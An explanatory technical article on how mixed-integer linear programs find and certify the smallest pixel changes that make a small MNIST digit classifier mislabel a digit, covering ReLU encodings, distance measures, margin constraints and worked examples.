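# Finding the smallest pixel changes that fool a digit classifier with 0-1 mixed-integer linear programming

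## Digit classifiers, adversarial examples and integer programs

A digit classifier takes a picture of a handwritten digit and returns a label from 0 to 9. Neural networks learn this task well from labelled pictures, but a small, well-chosen change to the pixels can make a trained network return the wrong label, even when a person would still read the digit correctly. For small networks, a computer can find the smallest such change. In *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti and Jo (2017) wrote a trained network as a set of linear constraints with one yes/no variable per unit, added the requirement that the network mislabel a given digit, and gave the problem to a commercial solver, which is general-purpose software for this kind of optimisation. Given enough time, the solver finds the altered picture with the least total change in pixel brightness and proves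 that no smaller change meets the requirement.

### The digits and the network

The pictures come from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits that is a standard test in machine learning. Each picture is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, which Fischetti and Jo scale to lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A classifier for these pictures has 784 inputs and ten outputs, one for each digit, and its prediction is the digit with the largest output.

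The hidden layers lie between the inputs and the outputs. In a fully connected network, every unit receives the outputs of all the units in the previous layer. It multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, called the bias, to get its pre-activation. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its pre-activation if that is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a ReLU with weights 2 and −3 and bias 1 has pre-activation 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 1 + 1 = −1 on the inputs 0.5 and 1, so it is off and outputs 0. If the second input falls to 0.2, the pre-activation rises to 1.4, so the unit switches on and outputs 1.4.

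The smallest network in Fischetti and Jo's experiments has three hidden layers of eight ReLU units each, followed by ten output units. Training sets its 6,514 weights and biases, which then stay fixed during any search for altered digits. After 50 passes through the training images, the network reached 93.04% accuracy on the test images, so it misreads about 7% of unaltered digits. It is a toy network, but Fischetti and Jo mainly wanted to learn whether a solver could handle such a model in practice.

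A picture's activation pattern records which hidden units are on and which are off for that picture. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, define a linear region as the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Within a region, each hidden unit either always outputs its pre-activation or always outputs zero, so every output of the network is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The problem is difficult only because these weights and constants can change from one region to another. With 24 hidden units there are 2²⁴ combinations of on and off, about 16.8 million, but Serra and colleagues prove that a network of this shape has fewer regions than that.

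### Adversarial examples and their distances

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) give the usual definition of an adversarial example, which they credit to Szegedy and colleagues (2013). An altered image x′ is an adversarial example for the image x if the distance between the two is small and the network's label for x′ differs from the true label of x. Fischetti and Jo's attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights, and may change any pixel by any amount within the brightness range.

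An untargeted search accepts any wrong label, while a targeted search requires a particular one, called the target label. Fischetti and Jo use a targeted search and choose the target by adding five to the true digit and keeping the last digit of the sum, so the network must classify a 0 as a 5 and a 6 as a 1. Every targeted adversarial example is also an untargeted one, as *Improving adversarial robustness of deep neural networks by using semantic information* (2020) points out, but not the reverse. The distance from a 0 to the nearest image that the network classifies as a 5 may therefore well be larger than the distance to the nearest image that it classifies as any wrong digit. To find the shorter distance, one can run a targeted search for each of the nine wrong digits and keep the closest result. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe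 the ordinary untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate way of doing this.

The definition also doesn't specify what "small" means. Researchers use four distances to measure it, and an example with two pixels can show how they differ. Suppose the pixels start at 0.1 and 0.2. One attacker raises the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.4. Another raises only the first, by 0.7.

| Distance | What it measures | Changes of 0.3 and 0.4 | Changes of 0.7 and 0 |
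|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| L-infinity | largest change to any one pixel | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The second attack is smaller by L0 and larger by L2 and L-infinity, while the two are equal by L1. "The smallest change that fools the network" is therefore meaningful only for a specified distance, and so is the minimum adversarial distortion, which is the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner list L0, L2 and L-infinity as the three widely used distances and warn that none of them perfectly matches what people perceive as similar.

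L1 is not on their list, but it has a technical advantage here because a sum of absolute values, unlike a sum of squares, fits into a linear program. *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng and Tedrake, 2017) gets a linear problem for L1 and L-infinity and a quadratic one for L2. L-infinity would therefore have worked too, and choosing L1 instead affects how the altered digits look.

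### Finding an example and proving that none is closer

Most methods for making adversarial examples are heuristic. A typical one computes which pixels raise the target output fastest, changes them slightly, and repeats until the label flips. The resulting adversarial example's distance from the original is an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distortion, but a closer example may exist. A failed attack also does not prove that the image is safe. Fischetti and Jo encountered this weakness in a related task, the search for the picture that maximizes a given hidden unit's output. Their preliminary gradient-based method often failed to find any picture that activated the unit, while the solver found the provable maximum.

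An exact search must find the closest adversarial example and prove that nothing closer exists. This was possible for single MNIST digits before anyone tried it with integer programs. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (September 2017), Carlini, Katz, Barrett and colleagues paired each of ten test images with all nine wrong labels. For each of the 90 pairs, they ran a heuristic attack to get a first adversarial example, then used Reluplex to look for a closer one. Reluplex is a solver that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions on a ReLU network can all hold at once. They did this for two networks and for both the L1 and the L-infinity distance.

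The method uses Reluplex to check whether any adversarial example lies within a given distance of the image. If one does, the method reduces the distance and checks again, until it finds none. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) calls this the first serious calculation of a classifier's exact robustness, but adds that the solver makes it slow and unsuited to large networks. Some of the 90 searches ran out of time. The method is also somewhat wasteful, because each check gives only a yes or no, and the solver never searches directly for the closest adversarial image.

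### Linear programs with yes/no variables

A linear program is an optimisation problem in which we choose values for some unknown quantities to make a weighted sum of them as small as possible, while keeping other weighted sums within set limits, such as at least 5 or at most 12. Efficient methods exist for solving such problems. A ReLU network can't be written directly in this form, because a unit that can switch off is not a weighted sum. It can be written with linear conditions if we give each unit a binary activation variable z, which is 1 when the unit is off and 0 when it is on. A linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer linear program, or MILP.

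Fixing all 24 binary variables leaves an ordinary linear program, so one could in principle solve up to 16.8 million linear programs and keep the best answer. Solvers instead use a search called branch and bound, which usually avoids most of that work. An invented case with one pixel and one unit shows how it works. The pixel has brightness 0.2. The unit has weight 2 and bias −1, and the picture counts as misread once the unit's output reaches 0.5. This happens when the brightness rises to 0.75, so the search should find a distance of 0.55.

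The solver first solves the LP relaxation, in which z can take any value from 0 to 1. With z = 0.5, the constraints let the unit output 0.5 at a brightness of 0.5, where the real unit would output 0, and the relaxation's minimum distance is 0.3. No real picture at that distance fools the unit, but the true minimum cannot be lower than 0.3, because every solution to the true problem is also allowed in the relaxation. The solver then branches on z. Setting z = 1 forces the output to 0, below the required 0.5, so the solver discards that branch. Setting z = 0 gives a true solution with a brightness of 0.75 and a distance of 0.55, which becomes the incumbent, the best feasible solution so far. No branches remain, so the incumbent is the proven minimum.

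In a network with 24 units, the solver mostly discards branches for another reason. Suppose the incumbent lies at distance 3.0, and the relaxation with two particular units fixed on has its optimum at 3.4. Then none of the roughly 4.2 million patterns that share those two settings can improve on the incumbent, and the solver drops them all together. If the lowest bound among the open branches is 2.1, the true minimum lies between 2.1 and 3.0, and the optimality gap is 0.9. Tjeng and Tedrake express the gap as a ratio (3.0/2.1 − 1, or about 43%) and run the search until the gap reaches zero. A search that hits its time limit still provides a usable image and a weaker guarantee that no adversarial example exists at a distance below the last proven bound.

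The solver now minimizes the distance directly, so one run replaces the series of yes/no questions. Tjeng and Tedrake believe this explains much of their speedup over Reluplex, because the objective lets branch and bound skip parts of the tree.

### The encodings of 2017

Five groups published versions of this encoding between May and December 2017, for different purposes. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, were concerned with self-driving cars and noisy sensors. They wanted a single number for a whole network, the smallest disturbance that could change its answer on any input it classifies with a chosen degree of confidence. They already measured the disturbance by the sum of absolute changes, or L1 norm. The problem is hard because both the input and the disturbance are unknown, and they solved it only for networks with 27 to 60 inputs.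 On MNIST they only checked whether a disturbance below a fixed size could change the answer for a given image. To give the solver a good starting point for the full problem, they also proposed fixing one input and minimising the disturbance for that input alone, which is very nearly the search that Fischetti and Jo later ran on their digits.

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, looked for bugs by checking whether any input from a given set can produce an output in another given set, so they had no distance to minimise. They tried the method on a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The solver established that, for every state in a range with the pole leaning four to five degrees to one side, the network scored the correcting push higher by the required margin. They note that adversarial examples are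 a special case in which the set of inputs surrounds one image.

Serra and colleagues used the encoding for a theoretical purpose, to count the exact number of linear regions in MNIST networks with 22 hidden units in two layers. This number is a common measure of how complicated a function a network can represent, and earlier work had only bounded it. Fischetti and Jo credit Serra and colleagues' paper for their own design of three layers of eight units.

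Tjeng and Tedrake, who wanted guarantees for safety-critical systems, came closest to the problem in this report. In November 2017 they took ten MNIST digits and nine target labels for each of two networks, let every pixel vary freely, and minimised the L1 distance. Some of the resulting changes affect only one pixel. In a second set of experiments they allowed only blurring, arguing that free pixel changes rarely occur in natural pictures.

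Fischetti and Jo claim originality, to the best of their knowledge, only for their applications of the model, which are pictures that maximise the output of a hidden unit and adversarial digits. Their preprint of December 2017 says that Serra and colleagues had independently proposed a similar model. The journal version, *Deep neural networks and mixed integer linear optimization* (Fischetti and Jo, 2018), credits Cheng and colleagues and Tjeng and Tedrake with similar models too, and mentions that an early version of Fischetti and Jo's paper had gone to a conference in November 2017.

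For the adversarial digits that claim seems too broad. In the journal version, Fischetti and Jo distinguish their work from Tjeng and Tedrake's by saying that they impose no pattern, such as blurring, on the changes, but only one of Tjeng and Tedrake's two sets of experiments imposes such a pattern. The other set has free pixels, MNIST digits, the L1 distance and proofs of optimality, and Carlini and colleagues had obtained exact L1 minima with Reluplex two months earlier. Fischetti and Jo have a stronger claim to novelty in the extra conditions they place on the altered digit, such as requiring the target label to win by at least 20% or limiting the change in each pixel to 0.2. Each such condition adds only a few linear constraints to an integer program.

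## Writing the network and the search as a 0-1 linear program

In Fischetti and Jo's program, one group of constraints reproduces the network's arithmetic and another describes the altered digit. The unknowns are the brightness of every pixel in the altered digit and the output of every unit. The trained weights and biases are constants.

### One ReLU unit

Suppose a unit receives a list of numbers y and has a list of weights w and a bias b. Its pre-activation is then wᵀy + b, where wᵀy stands for the weighted sum of the inputs. The program needs a variable x for the unit's output. Fischetti and Jo start by splitting the pre-activation into a positive part x and a negative part s:

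wᵀy + b = x − s, with x ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

The earlier unit with weights 2 and −3 and bias 1 has a pre-activation of −1 on the inputs 0.5 and 1. The values x = 0 and s = 1 satisfy these conditions and give the correct output, but so do x = 3 and s = 4, which give an output that is too high. Adding the same positive amount to both x and s leaves their difference unchanged, so the conditions prevent the output from being too low but not from being too high. A solver could then raise the output for the target label as far as necessary without changing any pixels, and it would report a minimum distance of zero.

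The program therefore needs something that forces δ to zero. Adding x + s to the objective would push both of them down, but it would also change the problem: the solver would favour pictures with pre-activations near zero, even if other pictures were closer to the original digit. Requiring the product of x and s to be zero would be correct, but a product of two unknowns is not linear. Fischetti and Jo instead use the binary activation variable z, which is 1 when the unit is off, in two if-then conditions:

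- z = 1 → x ≤ 0
- z = 0 → s ≤ 0

Modern solvers accept such conditions directly, under the name of indicator constraints. Internally, a solver may turn them into big-M constraints, which are ordinary linear inequalities:

- x ≤ M⁺(1 − z)
- s ≤ M⁻z

Here M⁺ and M⁻ are constants large enough that the pre-activation always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺.

If z = 1, the first inequality becomes x ≤ 0, and since x cannot be negative, the output is exactly 0. The equation becomes wᵀy + b = −s, so the pre-activation must be zero or negative, as it should be for a unit that is off. The other inequality becomes s ≤ M⁻, which excludes nothing because the pre-activation never falls below −M⁻. If z = 0, then s must be 0 and x equals the pre-activation, which therefore cannot be negative. The limit x ≤ M⁺ again excludes nothing. So z must be 0 when the pre-activation is positive and 1 when it is negative. When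 the pre-activation is exactly zero, z can take either value, and the output is zero in both cases.

For the unit with weights 2 and −3 and bias 1, inputs between 0 and 1 give pre-activations from −2 to 3, so M⁻ = 2 and M⁺ = 3 are large enough. When the inputs are 0.5 and 1, setting z = 0 would make x equal to −1, which violates x ≥ 0. So z must be 1, which gives x = 0 and s = 1. The false solution x = 3, s = 4 is no longer feasible, because z = 1 forces x to be 0 and z = 0 forces s to be 0.

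The constants must be valid for every picture in the search. If M⁺ were set to 1 for this unit, the program would exclude the inputs 0.5 and 0.2, on which the real unit outputs 1.4. The solver might then wrongly prove that no closer adversarial example exists, when the closest one had been excluded. Constants that are too large exclude no valid pictures, but they slow the solver down.

Other groups write the same unit a little differently. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, leave out s and use a binary variable that is 1 when the unit is on. Their four inequalities are exactly Fischetti and Jo's constraints with s replaced by x − (wᵀy + b) and the binary variable's 0 and 1 swapped. Cheng and colleagues use nearly the same inequalities, but with a single constant M for both sides.

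### The whole network

The full model repeats this construction for every unit, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs y of the next. Fischetti and Jo put a ReLU on each of the ten output units as well as on the hidden ones, so their smallest network has 34 ReLU units rather than 24. Its 6,514 weights and biases become the coefficients of 34 equations. The model has 886 variables: 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, and an x, an s and a z for each unit. If the output units were plain weighted sums, as in the networks of Tjeng and colleagues, only the 24 hidden units would need a binary variable.

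A first feasible solution to these constraints is easy to find, which is not true of many integer programs. Running the network on any picture, even random noise, produces one. The pixels determine the first layer's pre-activations, and the sign and size of each pre-activation determine z, x and s for its unit. The resulting outputs determine the second layer in the same way, and so on to the end. The solution for a given picture is unique, except that z can take either value where a pre-activation is exactly zero.

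Starting from the binary variables is much less reliable. Choosing z for every unit fixes which pre-activations must be positive and which negative, and a single picture has to satisfy all of these conditions. Suppose one unit switches on only when a certain pixel is brighter than 0.6, and another only when the same pixel is darker than 0.4. No picture turns on both, so any setting of z that has both units on is infeasible. Setting all the binary variables at random may well produce such a contradiction.

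Once the program also requires the target label, a picture gives a feasible solution only if the network classifies it as the target. When searching for the picture nearest to a given 0 that the network classifies as a 5, a real 5 that the network classifies clearly will usually do as a first incumbent, although a distant one. A fast heuristic attack should give a closer one. Fischetti and Jo suggest finding a starting picture by gradient descent and then letting the solver improve it, but they don't test this in the journal version of their paper.

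The encoding is exact because a ReLU consists of two linear pieces, and it extends to other piecewise linear units. Networks for larger images often contain pooling units, which reduce a small patch of values to one. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so it is already linear. For max pooling, which outputs the largest of its inputs y₁, …, yₜ, Fischetti and Jo use one binary variable zᵢ per input and require exactly one of them to be 1. The output x must be at least as large as every input, and zᵢ = 1 implies x ≤ yᵢ. With the inputs 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, x must be at least 0.8. Setting z₁ = 1 would require x ≤ 0.3, and setting z₃ = 1 would require x ≤ 0.5, so z₂ must be 1 and x = 0.8.

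Curved functions cannot be written this way. Cheng and colleagues also treat units that compute an arctangent, but they have to approximate the curve with quadratic pieces that are off by up to 0.0038. For those networks, they get only a lower bound on the smallest disturbance that changes the network's answer.

### Why the program cannot train the network

The same program would no longer be linear if it were used to choose the best weights. In training, the pictures are known and the weights are unknown. The products in the first hidden layer are still linear, since each multiplies an unknown weight by a known pixel. From the second hidden layer onwards, however, each product multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown output of the previous layer, which is not linear.

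*An Integer Programming Approach to Deep Neural Networks with Binary Activation Functions* (2020) avoids this problem for networks whose units output only 0 or 1. Linear constraints can express the product of a bounded weight and a 0-1 variable, so training such a network is a mixed-integer linear program. But each training picture produces its own activations, so it needs its own binary variables. With 24 hidden units and MNIST's 60,000 training pictures, the hidden layers alone need about 1.4 million binary variables.

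Fischetti and Jo also object to training by exact optimisation because it tends to overfit: the weights that provably fit the training pictures best tend to fit the peculiarities of those pictures too, and so do worse on new ones. This is not a drawback in the search for adversarial examples, because that search should exploit the peculiarities of one particular network.

### Measuring the change

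Let x̃ⱼ be the brightness of pixel j in the original digit and xⱼ its brightness in the altered one. The pixel's share of the L1 distance, |xⱼ − x̃ⱼ|, is not linear as it stands, so the program gives each pixel an extra variable dⱼ with two constraints:

- dⱼ ≥ xⱼ − x̃ⱼ
- dⱼ ≥ x̃ⱼ − xⱼ

The objective is then to minimise the sum of all the dⱼ. If a pixel rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the constraints are dⱼ ≥ 0.4 and dⱼ ≥ −0.4. These allow dⱼ to be 0.7, but that would increase the sum, so at the minimum dⱼ is exactly 0.4. This method wouldn't work for finding the most distant picture with some property, because maximising the sum would let the dⱼ grow without limit, and they would no longer measure the pixel changes.

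For a 784-pixel digit, this adds 784 continuous variables and 1,568 inequalities, but no binary variables. For the L-infinity distance, *Incorporating nonlinear distance metrics in mixed integer linear programming formulations* (Zhu, 2021) replaces all the dⱼ with a single variable W that must be at least as large as every change, and minimises W.

### Requiring the target label

The program also needs constraints to ensure that the network misclassifies the altered digit. Fischetti and Jo use nine linear constraints to require the target label's output to be at least 1.2 times each of the other nine outputs.

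Some margin is necessary because a linear program can require one quantity to be at least as large as another, but not strictly larger. Without a margin, the altered digit with the smallest change would normally have a tie between the target label and another digit, and its label would depend on how the software breaks ties. With the margin, the solver finds the nearest picture on which the target scores at least 20% higher than every other digit, though there may be a nearer one on which it leads by less.

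A ratio is a poor way to write this margin because the output units in Fischetti and Jo's model, as printed, are ReLUs and can all be zero at once. Zero is at least 1.2 times zero, so a picture that switches off all ten output units satisfies the nine constraints, even though no label has a higher output than the others. If such a picture is closer to the original than any real adversarial example, the solver will return it as the optimum. Whether this ever happens depends on the trained network. According to the captions, the target label does have the largest output for the altered digits that Fischetti and Jo show, so those examples are sound. The journal version uses the same condition.

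Without ReLUs on the output layer, the ratio fails in another way, because the outputs can be negative. Suppose the target digit has a score of −1.1 and the true digit has a score of −1.0. The true digit has the higher score, but the constraint still accepts the picture as misread, because −1.1 is larger than 1.2 times −1.0, which is −1.2. This error can occur only when all ten scores are negative, which the program allows.

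This second case may be closer to what people train. Three students at Erasmus University Rotterdam repeated Fischetti and Jo's experiments for their theses in 2021, and all three kept the factor of 1.2. One of them, van Dijk, could not reach the published accuracy with a ReLU on every layer and used softmax on the output layer instead (*Constructing Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, 2021). Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each of the ten scores and divides each result by the sum of all ten results. The resulting numbers are positive and add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities.

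Van Dijk argues that leaving out softmax makes no difference to the integer program, because softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the digit with the highest score also has the highest probability. That is a good reason to leave it out, and its exponentials would not fit into a linear program anyway. But the argument covers only the order of the scores, and the constraint depends on their ratio. Scores of 2.0 and 1.8 fail the constraint, since 2.0 is only 1.11 times 1.8. Subtracting 1.5 from every score gives 0.5 and 0.3, which pass easily. Softmax gives the same probabilities in both cases, so the constraint treats two identical predictions differently.

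A further problem arises if the integer program applies ReLUs to the output layer but the trained network does not. The program then replaces every negative score with zero, so any picture with ten negative scores gets ten zeros and passes the test, whichever label the real network gives it.

One of Zhu's results might come from a gap like this. Zhu held out 1,000 digits that the solver had altered, using the L1 distance, to fool the smallest network. A network trained only on ordinary MNIST digits classified 8.1% of them correctly. If this was the network the digits were meant to fool, as its matching accuracy of 93.2% on ordinary digits suggests, the figure should have been zero. A margin of 20% makes rounding an unlikely cause. All-zero outputs would explain the result, but so might another mistake in the procedure, so it is only weak evidence of such a gap.

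The remedy is to require a difference instead of a ratio. For some positive constant m, the program requires

target score ≥ other score + m, for each of the other nine digits

These constraints are also linear. Ten scores of zero now fail, because 0 is not at least 0 + m, and so does the pair −1.1 and −1.0. Adding a constant to all the scores no longer affects whether the constraints hold. The program should use the raw scores, without a ReLU, if the trained network does.

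Cheng and colleagues prove that one softmax probability is at least α times another exactly when its score is higher by at least ln α, so the margin m sets a minimum ratio between probabilities. In their example, the scores −1, 2 and 3 become the probabilities 0.0132, 0.2654 and 0.7214. The last two scores differ by 1, so the last probability is e, or about 2.718, times the one before it. Setting m to ln 1.2, or about 0.18, therefore makes the target label at least 20% more probable than any other.

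The program can also cover all nine wrong labels at once, using more binary variables. Cheng and colleagues use a variable cᵢ for each wrong label i and a big-M constraint that has an effect only when cᵢ = 1. For an untargeted search, at least one cᵢ must be 1, and the corresponding label must then score higher than the true one. The solver finds the label that needs the smallest pixel change, so one larger search replaces nine targeted ones.

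### A two-pixel example

A network with two pixels and two hidden units is small enough to solve by hand. The picture has brightness 0.5 in its first pixel and 0.2 in its second. The hidden units compute

- h₁ = ReLU(4x₁ − 2.4)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

Of the two labels, A always scores 0.6 and B scores h₁ + h₂. On the original picture, the pre-activation of h₁ is 4 × 0.5 − 2.4 = −0.4, so h₁ outputs 0, while h₂ outputs 0.2. Label B therefore scores 0.2, and the network chooses A.

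What is the smallest change that brings B level with A? (For simplicity, a tie counts as a win for B, so the margin is zero.) The pre-activation of h₁ lies between −2.4 and 1.6 for pixels between 0 and 1, which gives the constants M⁻ = 2.4 and M⁺ = 1.6. The second unit needs no binary variable, because x₂ is never negative and h₂ simply equals x₂. The complete program is to minimise d₁ + d₂ subject to:

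- 4x₁ − 2.4 = h₁ − s₁, with h₁ ≥ 0 and s₁ ≥ 0
- h₁ ≤ 1.6(1 − z) and s₁ ≤ 2.4z, with z equal to 0 or 1
- h₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.6
- d₁ ≥ x₁ − 0.5 and d₁ ≥ 0.5 − x₁
- d₂ ≥ x₂ − 0.2 and d₂ ≥ 0.2 − x₂
- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1

Because the program has only one binary variable, z, we can solve it by trying both values of z. If z = 1, the unit h₁ is off and contributes nothing, so x₂ alone must reach 0.6. The smallest change leaves the first pixel as it is and raises the second from 0.2 to 0.6, for a total change of 0.4.

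If z = 0, the unit h₁ is on, which requires x₁ to be at least 0.6. Label B then scores 4x₁ − 2.4 + x₂, and this must reach 0.6. Each further increase in the first pixel raises the score four times as much as the same increase in the second, so the smallest change leaves the second pixel alone. At x₁ = 0.7 the unit outputs 4 × 0.7 − 2.4 = 0.4, and the second pixel supplies the remaining 0.2. The total pixel change is only 0.2. There are no other values of z to check, so 0.2 is the proven minimum.

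An attack that follows the gradient does worse here. The gradient measures how fast the score of B changes with each pixel. At the original picture, it is zero for the first pixel, because h₁ is off and a slight increase in x₁ leaves it off, and 1 for the second. The attack therefore raises the second pixel until the label changes at 0.6. This is a change of 0.4, twice the minimum. The attack never changes the first pixel, because that pixel has no effect until it reaches 0.6, though it has a strong effect after that. Attacks that also start from other, randomly chosen pictures could find the smaller change.

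Requiring a margin increases the minimum distance in this example. If B must score at least 1.2 times as much as A, its score must be at least 0.72. The first pixel then has to rise to 0.73, and the minimum distance grows from 0.2 to 0.23. An additive margin of 0.12 has the same effect here because the score of A is fixed at 0.6.

### Adding conditions on the altered digit

Fischetti and Jo limit the change in each pixel to 0.2. This adds the constraint dⱼ ≤ 0.2 for every pixel but no new variables. Another of the Rotterdam theses, *Retraining deep neural networks using mixed integer linear optimization* (Koot, 2021), applies the same limit to a larger network.

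In the two-pixel example, a limit of 0.2 doesn't affect the optimum, which changes the first pixel by exactly that much. With a limit of 0.18, the first pixel can reach only 0.68, where h₁ outputs 0.32. The second pixel has to rise to 0.28 to make up the difference, and the total change goes up to 0.26. Below a limit of 0.16, the program has no solution. At 0.15, the pixels can rise to at most 0.65 and 0.35, which gives B a score of 0.55. A solver that reports no solution at this limit has proved that no picture within 0.15 of the original in every pixel fools the network. The smallest limit that has a solution, 0.16, is the minimum L-infinity distance from the original to a picture that fools the network.

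Limiting how many pixels may change is a more expensive condition. Fischetti and Jo mention it alongside the limit on each pixel, as though the two were much alike, but the variables dⱼ cannot count pixels. A pixel that changes by 0.01 and one that changes by 0.9 should both count as one. Zhu gives the necessary constraints. Each pixel gets a new binary variable uⱼ, with

−uⱼ ≤ xⱼ − x̃ⱼ ≤ uⱼ

When uⱼ = 0 the pixel must keep its original brightness, and when uⱼ = 1 it may take any value from 0 to 1. This is another big-M constraint, with M equal to 1 because no change can exceed 1. Requiring the uⱼ to add up to at most 3 limits the change to three pixels. The uⱼ add 784 binary variables to a program that had 34. Zhu uses the same variables to minimise the number of changed pixels directly, and finds these programs much harder to solve than those that use the L1 distance.

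Many other conditions need no binary variables. Setting xⱼ = x̃ⱼ for the pixels near the border keeps the background unchanged, and requiring xⱼ ≥ x̃ⱼ everywhere lets an attacker add white ink but not erase any. More generally, Tjeng and colleagues state that the solver can handle any set of altered pictures made up of one or more regions with flat sides, which are the regions that linear constraints can describe. Blurring the picture with an unknown filter produces such a set, because each new pixel is a sum of known brightnesses multiplied by the unknown filter weights.

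## Why minimising L1 distance changes only a few pixels

A unit of brightness change adds the same amount to the L1 distance in every pixel, but some pixels affect the network's scores much more than others. The smallest change that alters the label therefore usually moves the most effective pixels as far as they can go and leaves the rest unchanged. For a linear classifier with two labels, this rule gives the exact optimum. A ReLU network is linear only within separate regions of its input space, so it requires a further argument, which gives a weaker guarantee.

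### A linear classifier

In a linear classifier, each label's score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Suppose the true label's score is 0.6 higher than the target label's, and call this difference the gap. A pixel's effect is how much the gap shrinks when the pixel's brightness changes by one unit in the direction that shrinks the gap. Its room is how far its brightness can change in that direction before the pixel is fully white or fully black. A pixel with brightness 0.3 has room of 0.7 if brightening it shrinks the gap and 0.3 if darkening it does.

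Suppose the gap is 0.6 and ten pixels can each change by up to 1. Per unit of change, pixel P reduces the gap by 0.5, pixel Q by 0.4, and each of the other eight by 0.3. Changing P by 1 leaves a gap of 0.1, and changing Q by 0.25 closes it. The total change is 1.25, across two pixels.

Moving some of this change from P to other pixels increases the total change. If P changes by 0.1 less, the gap reopens by 0.05, and closing it again takes a change of 0.125 in Q or about 0.167 in a weaker pixel. This is a version of the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited weight with divisible goods, such as flour, taking those with the highest value per kilogram first. Here the weight is the brightness change, the value is the part of the gap that it closes, and the aim is to reach a fixed value with as little weight as possible.

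Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derive this rule for pixels limited to the range from 0 to 1. Their derivation uses linear programming duality, which also gives a quick way to check an answer. Imagine a payment of λ for each unit of gap closed. Changing a pixel by one unit costs 1 and earns λ × effect, so only pixels with λ × effect above 1 make a profit, and each makes at most (λ × effect − 1) × room. Since closing the whole gap earns at least λ × gap, and cost is earnings minus profit,

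total change ≥ λ × gap − sum of (λ × effect − 1) × room over the profitable pixels

The bound holds for any λ ≥ 0. With λ = 2.5, only P contributes to the subtracted term, so the bound is 2.5 × 0.6 − 0.25 = 1.25. The solution above has a total change of exactly 1.25, so no smaller total change can close the gap.

When each pixel can change less, more pixels have to change. Fischetti and Jo's limit lets each of the ten pixels change by at most 0.2. P then closes only 0.1 of the gap and Q only 0.08, which leaves 0.42. Each weaker pixel closes 0.06, so seven of them have to change. The optimum now changes nine pixels, with a total L1 distance of 1.8.

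The picture's original brightness also affects how many pixels change. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) studies the reverse problem, in which an attacker has a fixed L1 budget and wants to change a score as much as possible. The same ranking solves it. If every brightness from 0 to 1 is equally likely in every pixel, the best step changes, on average, more than twice as many pixels as the budget has units, at least for budgets of a reasonable size. With the paper's budget of 12, that means more than 24 pixels. The factor of two arises because a random pixel has, on average, only half a unit of room to change in a given direction. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are fully black, so they can brighten by a whole unit but cannot darken. The number of changed pixels should therefore be closer to the budget.

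### The same pixels under L2 and L-infinity

Under L-infinity, once one pixel has changed by some amount, changing the others by the same amount doesn't increase the distance, so every pixel that can help does change. The ten effects add up to 3.3, so changing every pixel by 0.6 / 3.3, or about 0.18, closes the gap of 0.6. The L2 distance squares each change, so one large change increases it more than several small changes with the same total. Its optimum changes each pixel in proportion to its effect, as long as no pixel reaches the limit of its allowed range.

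| What the search minimises | Change in P | Change in Q | Change in the weaker pixels | Pixels changed | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0.25 | none | 2 | 1.25 |
| L1, at most 0.2 per pixel | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 in seven of the eight | 9 | 1.80 |
| L2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.16 each | 10 | 1.75 |
| L-infinity | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 each | 10 | 1.82 |

If pixels could change without limit, the minimum distance in all three cases would be the gap divided by a measure of the pixels' effects called the dual norm. This is the largest single effect for L1, the square root of the sum of the squared effects for L2, and the sum of the effects for L-infinity. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses this formula to estimate which wrong label is nearest to a picture. In the example, the formula gives an L1 distance of 0.6 / 0.5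 = 1.2, all of it in P. But P can change by only 1, so the true minimum is 1.25.

The formula also shows that adding pixels with the same effect can reduce the minimum L-infinity distance without reducing the minimum L1 distance. If all 784 pixels of a digit had an effect of 0.3, the minimum L1 distance would be 2, the same as with two such pixels, but the minimum L-infinity distance would be less than 0.003.

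### From a linear classifier to a ReLU network

Within one linear region, a ReLU network is a linear classifier, so the ranking of pixels may carry over. Using the weights that apply in the picture's region, one can compute the distance at which the label would change. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) proves that this distance is the true minimum if it is no greater than the distance to the nearest edge of the region. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is only a lower bound on the minimum.

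The two-pixel network from the previous section falls under the second case. The edge of the region, where h₁ switches on, is only 0.1 away, while the label change calculated from the weights inside the region is 0.4 away. The true minimum of 0.2 lies in the neighbouring region. Ordinary training produces small regions, so this case is common. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein trained networks to have larger regions, and could then compute the exact minimum L2 and L-infinity distances this way for up to 99% of test images, depending on the dataset.

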